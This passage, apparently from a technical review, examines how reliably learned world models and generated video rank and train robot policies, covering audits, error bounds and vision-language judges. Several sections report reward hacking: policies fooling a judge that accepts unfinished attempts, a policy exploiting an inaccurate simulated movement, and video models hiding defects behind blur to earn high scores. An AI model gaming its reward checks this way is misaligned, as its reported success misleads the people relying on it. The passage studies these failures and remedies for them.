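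One policy, which had supplied part of the training data, had success rates of 0.91, 0.72, 0.56 and 0.47 on four groups of tasks in the simulator, which served as reality. In the generated world, its rates were 0.69, 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16. These were all too low, but they ranked the groups correctly. With random noise added, the generated world's rates were too high instead. At the three noise levels, the policy's success rates were 0.09, 0.06 and 0.00 in the simulator and 0.50, 0.28 and 0.12 in the generated world, again in the right order.

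The ranking of policies is less reliable across the two experiments. Averaged over the four groups, the undisturbed policy succeeded 67% of the time in the simulator and 42% in the generated world. With the least noise, it succeeded 9% of the time in the simulator and 50% in the generated world. A policy that nearly always fails therefore scored higher in the generated world than one that succeeds two times in three. The 8-point difference is within the reported uncertainty, but even a tie would be a serious error. Training would have the same problem, because it moves a policy away from familiar actions and towards those that the model overrates.

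GPT-4o recognized 95% of recorded successes in LIBERO and 81% of those by a physical robot, and it rarely labeled a recorded failure a success. The optimism about noisy policies must therefore come either from the video model or from GPT-4o's errors on generated frames, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Two studies compared policies' success rates in generated video with their success rates on physical robots. *WorldEval* (2025) fine-tuned a video model on 1,400 real trajectories, used it to evaluate four policies, and compared the results with more than 1,000 real trials. The correlation between real and generated success rates averaged 0.94 over three tasks. A conventional simulator of the same robot reached 0.41. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) also tested four policies, on opening and closing drawers. Its video model ranked them correctly, with an average error of 15.1 points,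 compared with 20.6 for WorldGym.

A random ordering of four policies would match the true ranking one time in 24. The drawer test used 36 attempts per policy, and the success rates in the generated world were 14%, 56%, 58% and 69%, so the order of the middle two depended on a single attempt. The strong correlations in both studies are probably due largely to the wide gaps between the best and worst policies.

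*PrimeSim* gives a harder test, using eight versions of one robot policy whose success rates in the LIBERO simulator ranged from 29% to 85%. Each version made 300 attempts in the simulator and 300 in the generated world. Success rates in the generated world put all eight versions in the correct order, and they differed from the simulator's by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most.

A simpler video model in the same comparison had an average error of 8.3 points and underestimated the best policies most. Three policies with real success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% scored 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%. Small leaks in the dynamics would produce this pattern, because a policy that succeeds more often has more successes to lose. Turning the same share of each policy's successes into failures would have preserved their order, but the model lost 15% of the successes of the first two policies and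 22% of the best policy's, which put the best policy last of the three.

### The pairwise identity and real audits

A learned world can rank policies correctly despite wrong values because, as Ariq and Ahmad showed, errors common to two policies cancel in the difference between them. To write this exactly, let g_π be the bracket in the formula for the value error,

g_π = (r̂ − r) + γ(P̂ − P)V̂_π,

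where V̂_π is the learned value of policy π. The error in the difference between two policies' values is then

[V̂(π) − V̂(π′)] − [V(π) − V(π′)] = H × (E_d[g_π] − E_d′[g_π′]),

where d and d′ are the real occupancies of the two policies.

Few errors are exactly the same everywhere, so Ariq and Ahmad also derive a bound. For any function c(s, a), which represents the shared part of the error,

|error in the difference| ≤ H × (E_d|g_π − c| + E_d′|g_π′ − c| + |E_d[c] − E_d′[c]|).

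The first two terms measure what each policy's error adds to the shared part, and the third measures how unevenly the two policies encounter it.

Suppose the dynamics are exact and a detector gives 0.05 too much reward on every frame in which the robot holds its cup. One policy holds the cup for 90% of its discounted time and another for 80%. At H = 100, their real values are 90 and 80, and their learned values are 94.5 and 84. The learned values are wrong by 4.5 and 4, but the difference between them is wrong by only 0.5. If c is the detector's error, the first two terms are zero and the third is exactly 0.5.

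To check such a ranking, the engineer needs audits, which are real attempts to compare with imagined ones. Ariq and Ahmad estimate the gap in real return between two policies by adding a correction to the imagined gap. The correction is the average of real return minus imagined return for the first policy, minus the same average for the second. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the model is, provided the audits are fresh and representative.

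The number of audits depends on how noisy the correction is. If each policy's error has variance σ² and the two errors have correlation ρ, one paired audit has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 would cut the number of audits to a tenth of what uncorrelated errors require. But on cheetah-run and walker-walk, the paired errors were almost uncorrelated even though the rankings were good, so starting both policies in the same state changed the noise in the correction by less than 3%.

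Audits still helped on walker-walk, where choosing by the model alone gave a normalized regret of 0.069. Auditing with 16 real episodes cut it to 0.032, and 64 cut it to 0.018. A method that used only real episodes and repeatedly discarded the weaker candidates reached 0.036 with 16 episodes and 0.012 with 64, so the learned model helped only when real episodes were scarce. On cheetah-run, where the model's choice was nearly perfect, a correction from 16 episodes added noise and raised regret from 0.0004 to 0.0031.

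Certifying a decision was much harder than making a good one. With 64 real episodes, the confidence intervals could certify 13% of the decisions on cheetah-run and none on walker-walk.

Ariq and Ahmad also tested continued training inside a frozen model, giving ten policies per task another 500 gradient steps each. Average real return fell by 22.4 on cheetah-run and 28.5 on walker-walk. The model's estimates fell by only 4.6 and 17.5, so they understated the drop by about 80% on cheetah-run and 39% on walker-walk. One cheetah-run policy's real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0 while the model's estimate rose from 371.6 to 372.9. With eight audits per policy, they detected two thirds of the harmful changes on cheetah-run and none on walker-walk.

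The average result differs from classic model exploitation, in which the imagined score rises while the real one falls. Here the imagined score usually fell slightly, but by less than the real score. The evidence covers only two simulated tasks, and the learned model predicts positions and velocities, not video.

### Success after training

Policies trained in generated video have nonetheless improved when tested outside it. *PrimeSim* started from a robot policy that succeeded in 61.7% of attempts in the LIBERO simulator and trained it for 200 steps entirely in generated video. A small classifier scored each frame, and an attempt received a reward of 1 if any frame was classified as a success. After training, the policy succeeded in 73.2% of simulator attempts. The success rates estimated in the generated world were 60.1% before training and 71.9% after, so training hardly changed the error.

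*World-VLA-Loop* includes tests on a physical robot. It trains a policy in the generated world, then runs the new policy on the robot, adds those attempts to the training data and fits the world model again. The table shows the results.

| Study and task | Tested in | Before | After first round | After refreshing the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PrimeSim*, ten LIBERO tasks | simulator | 61.7% | 73.2% | not tried |
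| *World-VLA-Loop*, six LIBERO tasks | simulator | 82.9% | 95.7% | not reported |
| *World-VLA-Loop*, placing a cup | physical robot | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| *World-VLA-Loop*, pushing a cube | physical robot | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The second round started again from the original policy, so its extra gain came from the better world model rather than longer training. But each physical result is based on 30 attempts, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points at a 50% success rate, so any single second-round gain could be chance. The total gain on the cup task, from 4 successes to 15, is much clearer.

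After the first round, the cube-pushing policy had learned to move in front of the cube, because the model simulated that movement inaccurately and rewarded it. The updated model was trained on data from such attempts and no longer made this mistake.

Refreshing relies on the version of the bound that uses average errors under a policy's own occupancy. Real attempts by the new policy sample that occupancy in the places where the old data were thin. Each new round of training needs fresh attempts. A real attempt labelled for success supplies data for both the dynamics and the reward, so how to split the budget between them matters less. *VLAW* (2026) takes this approach, refitting a separate vision-language reward model along with the world model before each round of policy training.

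The kind of failures in the data also matters. *World-VLA-Loop* trains its world model on near-successes, attempts that miss because of a small error in the gripper's position. Without these, the share of videos with the right outcome fell from about 90% to between 54% and 66% in three settings.

#### Short rollouts and real data

Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4, whose imagined trajectories all start from recorded play, was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from offline data alone. It also did better than agents trained to imitate the recordings. The bound for short rollouts can't explain this success. Its coefficient is about H even for one-step rollouts, and δ is near 1, so the bound allows any outcome. Short rollouts probably help because fewer of them drift into unfamiliar frames.

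*WorldSample* (2026) trains a physical robot by reinforcement learning on a mix of real and generated transitions. It reports higher final success on its manipulation tasks with less training on the real robot. A pretrained video model did poorly on the target robot until it was adapted to that robot's data, so it is risky to use a general video model as a training environment without first testing it on the target robot.

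#### Repairing the dynamics and searching for failures

Real attempts can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW*, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues for repairing learned dynamics, relies instead on judgements of which imagined trajectory is more realistic. If the judge prefers σ to σ′, training raises the probability

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ))),

where ℓ is the log-probability that the learned dynamics assign to a trajectory. The method asks for comparisons mostly where several models disagree.

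With 1,600 comparisons, single-transition accuracy in a 10 × 10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons started from random places. If every step had the same independent chance of error, the chance of a 20-step path with no error would rise from 7% to 57%. The environments were small puzzles, and a program stood in for the human judge. The repair experiment measured accuracy and uncertainty but did not train a policy in the repaired world.

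In *STRESSDREAM*, Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) search for starting noise that makes a video model generate a chosen failure. The same action can have several outcomes in generated video, depending on the random noise it starts from. If 5% of outcomes are failures, ten random samples include none about 60% of the time.

1. An engineer describes the failure in words, such as "the coffee beans spill".
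2. A vision-language model watches the generated video and gives the probability that the description is true.
3. The method adjusts the starting noise to raise that probability, while a second objective keeps the noise statistically typical so that the video stays plausible.
4. The robot prefers actions for which this search finds no serious failure.

The search found 94% of the failures, compared with 54% for ordinary sampling. Using it to choose actions raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%. This is planning for the worst case, but only among futures that are plausible under the learned model. If the model never predicts that the beans will spill, the search can't find that failure, so it doesn't protect against that kind of transition error.

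#### Text worlds and invented worlds

Total variation is easier to define for text than for pixels because text is discrete, but it can still count harmless differences. If a simulated terminal prints a different process number from the real one, its state is strictly wrong, even if no task depends on that number.

Agents that learn text games with a world model still use a lot of real interaction. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), three training runs needed 69,000, 94,000 and 97,000 real steps after a shared warm-up to reach 80% success on ALFWorld, a game of household chores. On ScienceWorld, a game of simple science experiments, they needed 69,000 to 93,000 steps to reach 40%. This much real interaction lets the agent discover errors that would remain if it practiced in a fixed simulator.

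No audit can measure V̂ − V in a world that a model invents from a prompt. The candy store in which SIMA 2 practised, for example, has no real counterpart, so V has no definite value there. An engineer can only test whether practice in invented worlds improves the agent in an environment that does exist.

### Judges of generated video

Reward errors alone can ruin training. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a policy on a simulated robot task using only rewards from a vision-language model. The simulator supplied the dynamics, so errors in a learned video model could not have contributed to the result. The vision-language model often classified attempts as successful too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut it was supposed to fit. Predicted reward rose during training, but the policy did not complete the task in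 any of five runs.

Their remedy is to rewrite the judge's instructions before training begins. They label clips from a few demonstrations, and a second model proposes new wording. Each version's score is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepts. The weight is small because accepting an unfinished clip does much more harm than rejecting a finished one. But a judge that rejects everything then scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so they repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result. The adapted judge improved policy learning, but the demonstrations are real recordings, so a judge used in a generated world would need the same check on generated clips.

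*World-Gymnast* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge and states in the prompt that the video came from a video prediction model and may contain artifacts. This may stop the judge from failing a good attempt because of a visual glitch, but it could also make the judge more likely to excuse an impossible event, such as a cup teleporting into the gripper. Measuring the effect would require checking the judge's verdicts on generated rollouts, as *World-VLA-Loop* does. In that paper, a general vision-language model judged the outcome correctly on 84%, 58% and 84% of generated videos in three settings, compared with 88%, 90% and 94% for the built-in reward head.

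Some developers also train the video model itself on a judge's scores, so reward errors can become dynamics errors. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found four recurring ways for generated robot videos to earn high scores without showing success. The videos hid physical defects behind blur or an obstruction, barely moved, simplified the background, or broke physical laws. A blurred grasp, for example, could hide a slip from both the judge and an agent that later trains on the video. Li and colleagues reduce the risk by making the judge describe the frames before it sees the instructions, and by giving no credit when the video doesn't show the essential step.

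### Why training can succeed when the bound allows any outcome

The six LIBERO tasks in *World-VLA-Loop* allow a rough comparison of the bound with measured results. If 11% of outcomes were wrong for every policy, as in the replays, each success rate could be off by 11 points and regret could reach 22 points. Training in the generated world led to an average success rate of 95.7%, about 3 points below the roughly 98.6% reached by training in the simulator itself, though the simulator figure averages over more tasks.

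One reason is that training needs a useful direction for improvement and can do without accurate values. Suppose a detector passes a share p of true successes and a share q of failures, and the dynamics are exact. A policy with real success rate x then appears to succeed at a rate of

q + (p − q)x.

Suppose a judge marks a fraction p = 0.7 of real successes and q = 0.3 of failures as successes. Policies that really succeed 20% and 60% of the time then appear to succeed 38% and 54% of the time. The values are wrong by up to 18 points, but the order is right whenever p is greater than q. Even a judge with 58% accuracy on equal numbers of successes and failures has p − q = 0.16, so it still gives a weak signal in the right direction. This may explain why *World-VLA-Loop* raised success on a LIBERO task from 73.9% to 88.0% with a vision-language judge, although a closely related judge had been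 right about only 58% of the videos for what appears to be the same task. Training with the built-in reward reached 91.9%.

The argument holds only if p and q are the same for every policy. Gumbsch and colleagues' policies could raise q by seeking out positions that fooled the judge, so their predicted reward rose without any real success.

Recovery is another reason. In the worst case, a rollout that diverges from reality never comes back, as when a dropped cup stays on the floor, but many robots can pick a dropped object up again. Suppose the simulated cup slips with probability 0.001 per frame when the real one doesn't, and the robot recovers it with probability 0.02 per frame. The share of rollouts in the wrong state then levels off at 0.001/0.021, or 4.8%, whereas without recovery it would reach 76% after 1,440 frames. The total variation bound can't account for recovery because δ doesn't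 measure what happens after a mistake. The benefit disappears if the video model can't depict a recovery or if the task allows only one try.

Finally, the successful experiments used little optimization. *PrimeSim* trained its policy for 200 steps, and *World-VLA-Loop* typically needed 20 to 40 steps per round. Both started from policies trained on real demonstrations, so the agents probably stayed near situations in the models' training data. Ariq and Ahmad damaged policies trained in the real environment by training them for 500 more steps in a frozen model. The performance of those policies could drop further than that of a robot policy that succeeded 13% of the time, and the two kinds of experiment differ in too many other ways to show how many steps are safe.
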